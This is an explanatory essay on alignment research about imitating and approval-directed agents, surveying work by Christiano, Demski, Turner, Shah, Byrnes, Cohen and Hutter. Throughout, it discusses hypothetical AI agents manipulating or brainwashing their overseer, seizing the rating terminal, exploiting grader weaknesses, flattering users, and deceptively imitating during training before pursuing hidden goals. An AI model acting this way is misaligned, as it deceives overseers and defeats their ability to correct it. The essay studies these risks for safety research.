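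The method can teach Arthur only what Christiano calls the intersection of his and Hugh's abilities, the tasks both can do in ways that Eva can't tell apart. This may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way to move. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a milder example, a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the AI can't learn to. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human, and an AI that then spends its time chasing stars may score very few points. Hugh can fix this by not collecting stars, but the AI then learns to ignore them too.

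Meeting halfway also takes a lot of work. Hugh has to understand how Eva tells his actions from Arthur's, which is easy if her rule is about stars and hard if she is a large neural network. Christiano suggests playing the game only occasionally. Arthur's action would usually go ahead, but sometimes the system would pause, Hugh would propose an action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would guess who proposed which. To exceed the intersection, designers would have to repeat the process with more capable helpers, and Christiano is less sure that this would work here than for approval-directed agents.

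Another repair is to improve the demonstrator. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano proposes that the AI imitate a human who has help from another AI, perhaps one that handles basic movements while the human decides how to combine them. Designers could then use the resulting agent as the next helper, an approach known as amplification.

Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, tested a modest version on three tasks in which skilled operators, controlling the robot remotely and without help, succeeded at most once in ten attempts. The tasks were carrying a plate of eight small tomatoes, passing a marker from one hand to the other and standing it on end, and pouring wine into a glass. An AI coding agent wrote "guardrails", small programs that adjust the operator's commands before they reach the robot, for example by limiting how far the plate can tilt. After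 each round, the agent studied the recordings and revised its programs. In one round of the marker task, the operator stood the marker up in nine of ten attempts but then toppled it while letting go, so the next version made the gripper hold still as its fingers opened and then withdraw straight up.

With the best guardrails, operators succeeded in 70 to 90% of attempts. Policies trained on the recordings succeeded in 60 to 70%, with the guardrails still running. The trials were small and covered three tasks, but they show that a robot can learn by imitation what its operators could rarely demonstrate unaided.

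The drawback is that the agent now copies a person and a program together, because Song and colleagues trained their policies on the adjusted commands rather than the ones the operators gave. The agent should then do nothing the pair wouldn't do, but this is a weaker assurance if nobody understands the program. They also kept whichever version of the guardrails had the highest success rate, so the method again relied on an explicit measure of success. That is harmless when the task involves a plate of tomatoes, but with a more powerful helper it would raise the same questions as any other goal.

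The remaining option is for the agent to maximise an objective instead of copying exactly. It could use inverse reinforcement learning to work out the person's goal and pursue it. Or a rater could score each attempt for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour, and the agent could maximise that score. This would solve the block-stacking problem, because any sensible rater would score a slow stack far above a collapsed pile.

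An agent that maximises a rater's score is very close to an approval-directed agent and has the same weakness. It may find an attempt that the rater mistakes for successful stacking. Christiano still called falling back on maximisation a sensible response, and the only one researchers really understood when he wrote. He kept working on direct imitation because he hoped to avoid some of maximisation's problems.

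### How capable an imitator can become

Even a perfect copy can do only what the person does. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, gave this as a reason to learn from people's evaluations instead. People can recognise a good result without knowing which actions lead to it, but they need to know those actions to demonstrate the task. They concluded that learning from demonstrations typically doesn't lead to strongly superhuman performance. This view is still standard, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that an imitator is by design not generally meant to outperform its expert. An imitator can still be worth having, since it may run faster than the person and nobody has to be present when it acts.

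The limit is less strict for an agent that imitates many people. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on statements by simulated experts about an invented world. In one experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts made different mistakes and the right answer was usually the most common.

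The model outperformed its teachers only when it gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers in proportion to their probabilities, as an exact copy would, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outperform its teachers. It can rely on experts who tend to write about subjects they know, or combine facts that no single expert holds together. All three methods require that someone in the group already has each necessary piece of knowledge.

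AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that an imitator can't learn how to discover things by watching people do it. His example is a program that learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning. It starts with random moves and improves over a million steps, each of which changes its weights, the numerical settings of its network. Byrnes then imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the program's moves, freezing the transformer's weights, and letting it play. He accepts that it might play well, but doesn't think it would keep improving over the next ten million moves and find strategies that weren't in its training data.

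Byrnes's reason is that the two systems store what they learn differently. The teacher learns by changing its weights millions of times, but the transformer's weights are frozen, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in the temporary calculations it makes for each move. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find the teacher's learning algorithm and run it, but a transformer can only find the closest approximation that fits into its own calculations. Byrnes thinks the same argument applies to imitating people. In his view, a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that is already in the training data, but it can't imitate the years of learning by which Joe would build a new field.

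One reply is that a language model can write notes on what it has worked out and read them later, so its reasoning isn't confined to a single pass through the network. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a model whose training data contained no linear algebra reads a textbook on the subject. Each sentence relates one unfamiliar concept to another, and the model has to make sense of them with weights that never change. Its own notes would be as hard for it to understand as the textbook. His critic thinks a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, and that a model that already knows so much might need few new concepts.

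Other commenters attributed the problem to transformers. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of reasoning steps in sequence before it produces its next word, regardless of its training. A design with a large, changeable memory might avoid this limit. That is a fair correction to the essay's title, but the imitators that exist now still have the limit. Some commenters also cited experiments in which transformers seemed to have learned how to learn. Byrnes suspects that these models had only picked up their teachers' best strategies. He proposes cutting off the training data while the teacher is still improving, to see whether the student keeps improving past that point.

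In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the nearest thing to his linear algebra experiment. They trained language models on text from before 1931, gave them a few example Python programs, and asked for new ones. The models did far worse than similar models trained on the modern web. All their correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. The most impressive was a function to decode a simple cipher, which the model wrote by changing a plus to a minus in the function that encodes it.

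This fits Byrnes's prediction but isn't conclusive. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and results were improving slowly and steadily with scale. The successes of today's strongest language models don't show what imitation alone could have done, because developers also train those models with rewards.

If Byrnes is right, a copycat stays roughly as capable as the people in its recordings until someone trains it on new recordings. Its designers could add a separate algorithm that learns from experience, but whatever that algorithm discovers won't be something a person has done, so the assurance that comes from copying people doesn't apply to it.

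Developers already have a strong incentive to supplement imitation with other training. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, started with a robot policy trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then let robots practise while people recorded which attempts succeeded and sometimes stepped in to correct them. They trained the policy further with each action marked as better or worse than expected, so that it could produce the better kind on request. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Christiano expected something like this. He worries less that imitation will become dangerous as it is scaled up than that it may stop working, and that people will then replace it or add something else.

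## Arguments over whether a bad action could still win approval

Arthur, the approval-directed agent, takes whichever action its overseer Hugh would rate highest. It therefore avoids perverse instantiation only if Hugh would never rate a harmful action highest. Christiano made an optimistic argument about this in an essay on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, and other researchers have disputed it since.

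### The crater of good-enough behaviour

Christiano argues that a machine needs to know little about people to predict that they would disapprove of being killed. The same crude knowledge is enough to predict that a person wouldn't kill the user, so he applies the argument to imitating agents too. He pictures the possible interpretations of what people want as a landscape, with the right one in the middle of a huge crater. An agent whose interpretation falls anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and won't manipulate the answer. The user can then correct the agent's remaining mistakes, so agents that start at different points in the crater end up in the same place.

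By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky objected that a machine might learn too simple a rule from human decisions, namely that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, and define utility slightly wrongly. It could then predict that Hugh would approve of a plan that scores well by that definition and kills him. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the question is how hard it would be for a machine to notice the mistake. He allowed that it might look so obvious only because we are humans predicting other humans, but he still thought it would be easy to avoid. The language models built since then are evidence for his view, since any of them would predict that Hugh objects to being killed.

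Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument works for sampling but not for optimising. If an agent picked at random from the kinds of actions people ordinarily take, small errors in its model of Hugh would rarely matter. But an agent that searches for the highest-rated action may find one far outside that range that scores higher than anything its designers had thought of. Bostrom's frozen smiles are an example of such an unforeseen maximum. Arthur's model could therefore be right about killing Hugh and almost every other action but wrong about the action it rates highest.

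Christiano later described the crater as a "basin of attraction", because an agent that roughly knows what its overseer wants also knows that the overseer would like it to know better. Jeremy Gillen criticises this version in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares AI developers to people who have to build an ocean-going cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They can find and fix leaks and bad handling there, but to prepare the ship for a storm after ten years of wear, they have to calculate stresses that no lake can produce. Gillen thinks AI developers have no theory for the equivalent calculations, so they would fix every flaw they could see, but not those that appear only after the AI has learned a great deal, thought hard about its own aims and helped to redesign itself.

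Gillen grants that each fix makes success more likely, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly and thinks this approach will almost certainly fail. He reached that estimate by listing flaws that could survive testing and judging how plausible each one is. He acknowledges that someone who sets out to imagine flaws may well overestimate the danger.

### How a wider search changes the odds

A small calculation shows how much Carey's distinction could matter. Suppose that one possible action in a million deceives Hugh, and that he rates every deceptive action above every honest one. If Arthur considers $n$ actions drawn at random, the probability that at least one of them is deceptive is

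$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

| Actions considered | Chance of meeting a deceptive one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Arthur takes any deceptive action it comes across. Hugh is an excellent judge by any ordinary standard, and equally good in every row of the table. Making Hugh ten times harder to deceive only lets Arthur consider ten times as many actions at the same risk.

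This is a case of the optimiser's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one they have overestimated, and the tendency grows with the number of options. The standard remedy is to distrust very high estimates. Suppose Hugh gives his top rating to all the deceptive actions and to one honest action in ten million. Deceptive actions then outnumber honest ones ten to one among the top-rated actions, so anyone who knew these figures would treat a top rating as a sign of deception.

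The remedy requires accurate figures for how often the judge is wrong, and nobody has those for Hugh. It also helps only a decision-maker who uses the rating to estimate something else, such as how much good the action will do, whereas Arthur maximises the rating itself. Unless longer reflection would expose the trick, Hugh would give the deceptive action the highest rating, so by Arthur's standard there is no error to correct.

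The calculation assumes that Arthur draws actions at random, which a capable agent wouldn't do. If Arthur uses its model of Hugh to steer the search towards high ratings, it may reach a deceptive action in far fewer than a million tries. If it considers only actions that a sensible person might propose, deceptive ones could be much rarer than one in a million. Limiting the search to ten actions would be safe under almost any assumption, but Arthur would miss most of the good ideas that a wider search would find.

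### Tampering with the score and with the overseer

"Wireheading" means getting a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski distinguishes an easy wireheading problem from a hard one.

In the easy problem, the agent tampers with its own scoring program. An agent that predicts its future reward and tries to maximise it will rewrite the program if it can, because the rewritten program will give it more reward. Designers can prevent this by having the agent score its plans with the current program. Suppose the agent considers editing the program to award a million points for doing nothing. The current program gives a very low score to a future in which nothing gets done, so the agent rejects the plan.

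The hard problem arises when the score depends on a person. Suppose the present program scores a result by how much Hugh likes it. A plan to drug Hugh into liking everything would then score highly without changing the program. Demski's remedy is to treat the human the same way as the program and have the present Hugh judge the plan, as in the safer version of Arthur described earlier.

| What scores the plan | Plan to rewrite the program | Plan to brainwash Hugh |
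|---|---|---|
| The program as it will be afterwards | Accepted | Accepted |
| The present program, which counts Hugh's later satisfaction | Rejected | Accepted |
| Hugh as he is now | Rejected | Rejected |

The remedy also deals with some attacks that end before Hugh can respond. A reader of Christiano's 2014 proposal described a single action that cuts the connection to the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings, giving Arthur as long as it needs to seize the terminal and enter a perfect score. Hugh would reject that action if he judged it beforehand.

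However, Hugh can't judge a plan without finding out what it is. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano concedes that if designers train Arthur on ratings that Hugh actually gives, Arthur has an incentive to propose actions that manipulate Hugh when he looks at them, even if nobody ever carries them out. He reports that some safety researchers consider this fatal to the design. Demski's remedy doesn't help here, because it relies on an unmanipulated Hugh, and Hugh can be manipulated as soon as he starts reading the plan.

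Another reader isolated the problem with a thought experiment in which Hugh is copied into a computer simulation. For each action Arthur could take, a fresh copy reads a detailed description and registers its approval on a dial. If Arthur takes the action with the highest reading, it will take one whose description brainwashes the copy. One reply was that this search selects descriptions for their effect on Hugh rather than actions for their effect on the world, so the chosen action might be pointless rather than harmful when Arthur carries it out. This is somewhat reassuring if the deceived Hugh is a simulation that the computer then deletes, but less so if he is the real overseer, who goes on rating actions with impaired judgment.

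Christiano's main safeguard is to make each action small. If Arthur can only choose which key to press next, no single option can contain an argument that could take over Hugh's mind, or a complete plan to escape his control. Designers who want Hugh to judge whole plans lose this protection, although they can still watch a plan unfold and stop it. But small actions are harder for Hugh to rate. He can't rate a keystroke unless he knows what it is for, so somebody has to explain it, and an explanation from Arthur could itself be manipulative.

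### Agents that optimise for a grader

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing at first with Garrett Baker, argued for abandoning this whole family of designs. Turner calls an agent a grader-optimiser if its main or only aim is to find the plan that a grader scores most highly. The grader can be a person, a model of a person or a program. Arthur meets this definition.

Turner does not object to scoring an AI's behaviour during training, or to an agent that compares its options. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimiser, because he wants a good day. He would be one if he only wanted to come up with a plan he would rate as fun.

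Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can turn him into "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well, or "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first, both do their homework. Then evaluation-child works out that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans involving the teacher slightly higher. He starts working a little less and spending more time near the gym.

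Much later, when he is far more intelligent than any human, evaluation-child studies his mental model of his mother for weaknesses. He finds that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child never looks for such weaknesses, because scribbling wouldn't get any work done. Evaluation-child is exploiting his model of his mother, so she doesn't have to be in the room, or even alive. The same would be true of Arthur, which acts on its predictions of Hugh's ratings.

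Turner thinks a better grader would not solve the problem. He imagines a team of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce. There are so many possible plans that one will contain a sequence that impairs the minds of the whole team, so that they stop early and write down an enormous number. Turner expects the same trouble if the task is to plant flowers or pet dogs, so he attributes it to the design rather than to the complexity of human values. One part of the design tries to fool the grader while another tries not to be fooled.

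Turner argues that checking a plan stops being easier than inventing one when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to get past it. He was about 95% confident that people would not manage to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat more intelligent than the agent. These figures are his personal judgments, not experimental results.

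Turner makes an exception for agents with few options. Arthur chooses between single actions, and there are exponentially fewer of those than there are plans. If Arthur has only a handful of actions to choose from, Turner expects little trouble from manipulative ones. But he expects a clever agent to find some seriously manipulative actions if an action can be three paragraphs of English. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{150}$, or $10^{600}$, texts of 150 words. Almost all of them are gibberish, but they include every persuasive argument of that length that the vocabulary allows. Today's AI agents work mostly by writing text and code, so the exception covers few of the jobs people want to give them.

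A grader can also be safe if it gives full marks to one plan that its designers wrote in advance, and nothing to any other. The agent then has nothing to exploit, but it can never come up with anything its designers couldn't have written themselves.

### Whether instilled values would be safer

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments on Turner's essays that the danger is important. But he disputed the conclusion that designers should give up on graders, and asked what they should do instead.

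Turner proposes building something like value-child, an AI that cares about diamonds and not about anyone's assessment of its plans for making them. Shah points out that trainers may instil the wrong value. The mother might end up with "almost-value-child", who values challenging work for its own sake, signs up for harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers who want diamonds might reward an AI for showing them a picture of diamonds that they mistake for real ones. Or they might reward it for thinking about how to make pretty, transparent rocks, which happen to be diamonds during training, and years later it could fill the universe with clear quartz. In each case, a capable agent pursues the wrong goal without any interest in fooling a grader.

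Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. People love their mothers for a lifetime without an exact definition of love. He thinks of a value as a collection of decision-making habits, such as adjusting a plan if it could easily produce more diamonds. A machine that lost one of these habits would miss some opportunities, but it wouldn't turn against diamonds. But one badly overrated plan can ruin a grader-optimiser, because the agent searches for the plan with the highest rating. Shah answered that he was worried about a value aimed at pictures or quartz from the start, rather than a missing habit. The agent would pursue such a value with all its ability.

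Turner and Shah also disagreed about whether an agent with its own values would avoid looking for errors. One commenter imagined value-child reading about neurosurgery and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake, but said the child wouldn't be looking for plans that only seem good. Shah's counterexample was an AI that makes diamonds in many factories and thinks of saving energy by allowing some impurities. At that scale, even a 0.001% saving is worthwhile, so the AI has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. A person who wanted diamonds might see this as a search for loopholes in the concept, even though the AI sincerely values diamonds.

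Shah also thinks that graders could be better than Turner allows. A grader that sees only an instruction to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond has almost no chance of judging it correctly. A grader that could also inspect the reasoning behind the instruction and the agent's whole training history would do much better. It could refuse plans that would make the agent more intelligent without improving the grader to match. It could still make errors, as long as this particular agent couldn't exploit them. Whether anyone can build a grader that understands so much is a large, separate question.

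Shah also doesn't think an agent is safe just because it considers only two or three plans, since its safety then depends on how it came up with them. Likewise, the one-in-a-million figure in the calculation above depends as much on where the actions come from as on Hugh.

Turner is right that a grader-optimiser with many actions to choose from has a reason to look for its overseer's mistakes, and that an agent with well-chosen values of its own doesn't. That would favour instilling values if both methods started out equally accurate, but nobody knows how far the instilled values would be from the intended ones. Shah said he could have accepted the milder conclusion that grader optimisation has problems but might still be the best approach available.

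Both expected training to produce agents with direct goals, and Turner wrote that "we thankfully won't get" grader-optimisers. More recent evidence makes this less certain. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which graders reward a certain style of programming and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Later versions more closely followed the style they had been led to believe the grader preferred. This shows that reinforcement learning can push a model towards caring only about its grade, though these versions fell well short of that.

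### Pride and the imagined overseer

Demski left open how designers could trust the learned human model that has to stand in for Hugh. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes looks to human psychology for help, arguing that people who act out of pride already do something like what Demski proposed.

Suppose a woman takes pride in her honesty, partly because she greatly admires a mentor who values it, and his praise would mean a lot to her. She could perhaps win it by tricking him into thinking that she is honest. But she imagines how appalled he would be by the plan itself, so it feels wrong and she drops it. The imagined mentor plays the role that Demski gives to the present Hugh, and because he is in her head, he can judge every plan she thinks of.

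Byrnes attributes this to what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothetical part of the brain's built-in reward system. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he describes it as making people feel good when someone they are with thinks well of them, and by extension when they imagine someone thinking well of them. The imagined person may be absent, dead or fictional. This matters for safety because nobody can brainwash a fictional character into approving of them.

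Ordinary rewards would probably not have the same effect on a machine. Byrnes imagines an owner who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to develop a desire to be noticed following the rules, and a robot with that desire could still break them when nobody is looking.

The analogy is evidence that a capable mind can work in the way Demski described at least some of the time, but it doesn't show that the method is reliable. Proud people sometimes lie, and Byrnes accepts that other motives can outweigh pride. He is also thinking of a hypothetical future AI that learns as the brain does, and he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe design.

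In a later essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he worries that people may be honest only because there is always some chance of being caught, whereas a superintelligence could be certain of getting away with a lie. But he says he hates the thought of being caught lying even to people who wouldn't mind, while he is hardly bothered about annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He takes this as a sign that his pride depends on being honest, not on being liked. He tentatively concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquired them in the right way.

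Acquiring them in the right way is difficult if the AI learns from an overseer's approval. The AI has come across well whenever Hugh approves of something it did, but it may not always have been honest. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He expects an AI motivated by Hugh's immediate approval to flatter Hugh, which language models already do to some degree with their users, and one motivated by Hugh's eventual approval to brainwash him.

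Demski describes a similar difficulty with an AI that learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. The rule "whatever people labelled as building a bridge" will always fit the labels at least as well as the rule people had in mind, so more labels cannot rule it out. Arthur would make the corresponding mistake if it predicted the number that someone enters as Hugh's rating instead of what Hugh would think on reflection. Demski suggests asking people to comment on the AI's hypotheses as well as on examples, which would require the AI to explain its hypotheses in terms they understood.

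Even if the stand-in for Hugh starts out accurate, designers have to decide whether to keep updating it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes finds both choices unacceptable. Suppose the stand-in has learned that Hugh objects to drugging people, and the AI then invents a lamp that makes everyone who sees it cheerful and compliant. If the designers have stopped updating the stand-in, it may not treat the lamp as a kind of drug, because nothing like the lamp existed when the stand-in was learning. If they are still updating it from Hugh's ratings after he has been exposed to the lamp, the stand-in will learn that he approves of the lamp.

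One reader of Byrnes's earlier essay raised the same concern about people. If someone acts to please an imagined judge, and the judge's opinions drift from what is good, no outside feedback corrects those opinions. Gillen describes three ways such a judge could fail as the agent becomes more intelligent. If the agent's picture of Hugh stays crude, the agent can easily win arguments against him and make excuses to him. If it consults him only when it thinks he knows more than it does, it will eventually stop consulting him. And if it imagines Hugh in enough detail to know his biases and blind spots, it can avoid whatever he would notice and still do things he would reject on reflection.

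## Arguments over whether an accurate imitator would be dangerous

An imitating agent isn't trying to please an overseer, so it has no reason to look for mistakes in the overseer's judgment. Critics of imitation worry instead that, because people make plans, a machine that predicts them very well may have to contain a planner, which might pursue a goal other than good imitation.

### Why taking over would be a bad imitation

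Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced machine trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. A machine that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. Training pushes an imitator to be hard to tell apart from people, so a more advanced imitator should be less likely to make such a mistake.

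The argument for safety also applies to imperfect imitators. A robot imitating a builder might knock over its blocks, but it would have to imitate far less accurately than that to conquer the world. The argument covers only machines that learn just by imitation. Cohen and Hutter consider agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term dangerous, and they want regulators to treat those agents separately from imitators. Their claim doesn't cover the strongest current language models, because developers also train those models with rewards.

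Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. They restate the arguments in their own words and fill in missing steps, so their versions are sometimes bolder than the originals. According to them, Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build, and the writer Gwern Branwen thinks his is only plausible enough to discuss.

### Does copying a planner mean learning to plan?

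In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that a flexible learner trained on human decisions should approximate the process behind them, which includes planning. It probably won't get that process exactly right. For example, it might learn to plan but not learn that people plan only over a limited period. It could then seek power or resources as a means to its ends, which none of the people it learned from did.

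Cohen and Hutter call their version of this the Simplicity of Optimality Argument. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". A learner that prefers simple explanations may therefore conclude that some of the recorded actions were optimal, and act optimally itself in similar situations. The optimal way to achieve X typically involves taking control of humanity first, to make sure nothing goes wrong.

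Cohen and Krueger had already debated this in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), an online discussion that Cohen started. Cohen's reply assumes an ideal predictor, which begins with many hypotheses about where the recorded actions come from and shifts its confidence towards those that predict them well. Let $O$ be the hypothesis that the person is an optimal planner with some goal, and $H$ the hypothesis that the person plans like a human. After $n$ recorded actions,

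$$\frac{P(O \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)}{P(H \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)} = \frac{P(O)}{P(H)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(a_i \mid O)}{P(a_i \mid H)}$$

Suppose that $O$ takes 100 fewer bits to describe than $H$, and that each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability. $O$ then starts out $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as likely as $H$. But if $O$ gives each of the person's actions a tenth of the probability that $H$ gives it, $H$ is more likely than $O$ after 31 actions. An imitator might learn from millions of actions, so simplicity alone can't keep a hypothesis more likely if it keeps making worse predictions.

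One worry is that the recorded actions might happen to be optimal in a few kinds of situation. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain all its data together, and "people act like people, except in situations A, B and C, where they act optimally" is a more complicated explanation than "people act like people". Nobody could collect a dataset of purely optimal actions either, because people can't recognise them. Cohen and Hutter also think the argument relies on two different ideas of competence. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is competent in the ordinary sense, but that is very different from seizing the world's resources to make sure the paper is good.

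This is a convincing answer to the claim that an imitator would mistake people for optimal planners, but it is less convincing against Krueger's original example. Suppose every recording shows someone doing an afternoon's office work. A planner that cares about the next month and one that cares about the next million years might fill in the same spreadsheet, because neither can do much about the distant future that afternoon. Every factor in the product is then 1, however many afternoons the learner sees, and the simpler hypothesis remains more probable. The two planners would behave differently only when they got an opportunity that nobody in the recordings had. Broader recordings would help, since people also take holidays, abandon projects and spend their savings, which a planner with an unlimited horizon would do much less.

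Krueger called Cohen's reply a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was. He pictured a neural network learning through "aha" moments, with corrections in between. It might discover planning first and only later learn the shortcuts and restrictions people plan with, which would leave a dangerous period in the middle of training. In ordinary behavioural cloning, though, training only compares the network's outputs with the recordings, and nobody acts on those outputs. A short phase of unrestricted planning would do no harm unless someone deployed the network at that point, or the planner found a way to keep the rest of training from changing it.

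Krueger's post was tentative. He acknowledged that mistakes in copying a person might be fairly harmless, and that designers could restrict the model to rule out planners. Cohen wouldn't want to exclude planners, because he thinks the purpose of imitating humans is to get a planner that is weak, conservative and lazy, as humans are.

Yudkowsky raised a closely related objection to Christiano, that a predictor might take people to be maximising a slightly wrong utility function. Christiano replied that this would be an obviously bad prediction, because the learner would keep seeing people do something else, and the calculation above supports his reply. The reply is stronger for an imitator than for Arthur, because an imitator does something it thinks a person is likely to do, whereas Arthur searches for the highest-rated action.

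In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that a machine that can simulate a human reasoning about means and ends has, somewhere inside it, "the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". Cohen and Hutter turn this into the Rational Subroutine Argument by adding that the part with this ability will discover that controlling humans serves its ends, and will therefore control them.

They reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do. Suppose an imitator uses such a routine to work out how a person would get computers manufactured by sending emails and making payments. The routine produces a plan, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails. Running the routine would itself carry out the plan only if the available actions were changes to the memory of the computer running it, and simulating a human's reasoning never requires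 planning with those actions.

That answers the argument as they state it, because having an ability isn't the same as using it for one's own ends. In his sentence, Yudkowsky claims only that an imitator would have the ability, which is harder to dispute. The ability also matters in practice, because people do connect imitators to email accounts and payment systems. The result then depends on whether the imitator's plans resemble those a human would make, which was Krueger's question.

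A machine that imitates people might plan because they do, or its imitation might result from planning how to predict them. In a later discussion among alignment researchers, one participant said that the language models of the time looked much more like the first kind. It was easier to get them to solve a hard problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by asking them to predict something that depended on the solution. Others doubted that argument alone could settle the question for future models.

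### What would an inner planner think it could affect?

Cohen and Hutter draw the Attention Director Argument from Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), which criticises the idea of an "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions and so supposedly needs no goals. Yudkowsky replied that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Applied to imitation, the argument is that a machine must choose what to pay attention to in order to predict very well. Those choices serve the goal of predicting accurately, and most goals are easier to achieve with control of humanity and its resources, so the part of the machine that makes the choices will try to take control.

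Cohen and Hutter first point out that predicting someone's next action is a short-term goal, which makes a takeover much less useful. Their main reply concerns what this inner part, the subagent, would believe about its own choices. Suppose it is deciding whether its next calculation should be about a person's mood or the grammar of their sentence. It could believe that its choice affects only the calculation and the accuracy of the resulting prediction, or that its choice also changes the state of a physical computer on Earth and, through that computer, the outside world. Cohen and Hutter call the first belief Model N and the second Model M.

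Both models fit everything that has happened to the subagent. Its choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before the prediction was finished, and nothing afterwards matters to its goal. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect it to believe the simpler model, Model N, and to be unaware that it could influence the world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires information beyond what a machine needs to predict people. Such a machine already has to know a lot about the Earth, including the computer it runs on, but a description of the Earth covers only what the subagent actually does. To compare its options, the subagent also has to know what would happen if it did something else, so it needs additional rules linking each possible choice to the state of one particular computer. In Model N, it only has to change one variable in a small calculation.

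Calculations have physical side effects. Yudkowsky's essay mentions that a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room, and a reader recalled that programmers used to race large drives by making them inch across the floor. Cohen and Hutter accept that a calculation might be able to use such effects to break out of a computer's normal operation. But computers are built to prevent this, so it is unlikely to happen by accident. A subagent that believes Model N also has no reason to try it, unlike the programmers, who knew there was a floor for the drives to move across.

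This reply is strong when the machine learns from a fixed set of recordings, since no prediction can change what a recorded person did. It doesn't prove that the subagent could never arrive at Model M. A machine that has read about data centres may be able to work out effects it has never observed, and it's unclear how much complexity the extra rules would add when the machine already knows so much. Cohen and Hutter argue more convincingly that believing Model M wouldn't improve the machine's predictions, so training wouldn't favour it.

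That point fails if developers let the consequences of predictions influence training. If they release several versions of a predictor and keep the one whose predictions come true most often, they may select a version that makes people easier to predict. Yudkowsky imagined an extreme case in which an Oracle fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a rule called consequence-invariance, which forbids selecting a predictor for its effects on the world. This includes indirect selection, such as choosing between saved versions by the errors they made after deployment.

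Even with that rule, a dangerous subagent might appear by chance. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the best-known account of how this could happen. It calls it mesa-optimisation when a trained model is itself an optimiser, with an objective that may differ from the one used to train it. In deceptive alignment, the model understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to its own objective.

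In the Deceptive Alignment Argument, as applied to an imitator, the network contains a subagent with its own goal. The subagent knows that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training will alter it if it predicts badly, and that its outputs will affect the world after deployment. It therefore imitates people faithfully during training to avoid being altered, and pursues its own goal later. This network would do just as well on the recordings as an honest imitator.

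Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, so extending them to imitation needs a separate argument. They also doubt that the subagent would have the necessary beliefs, since it doesn't need to model a world that continues after the next adjustment to the network, or even have any concept of itself. Existing planning programs compare the effects of their options without identifying themselves with anything in the world.

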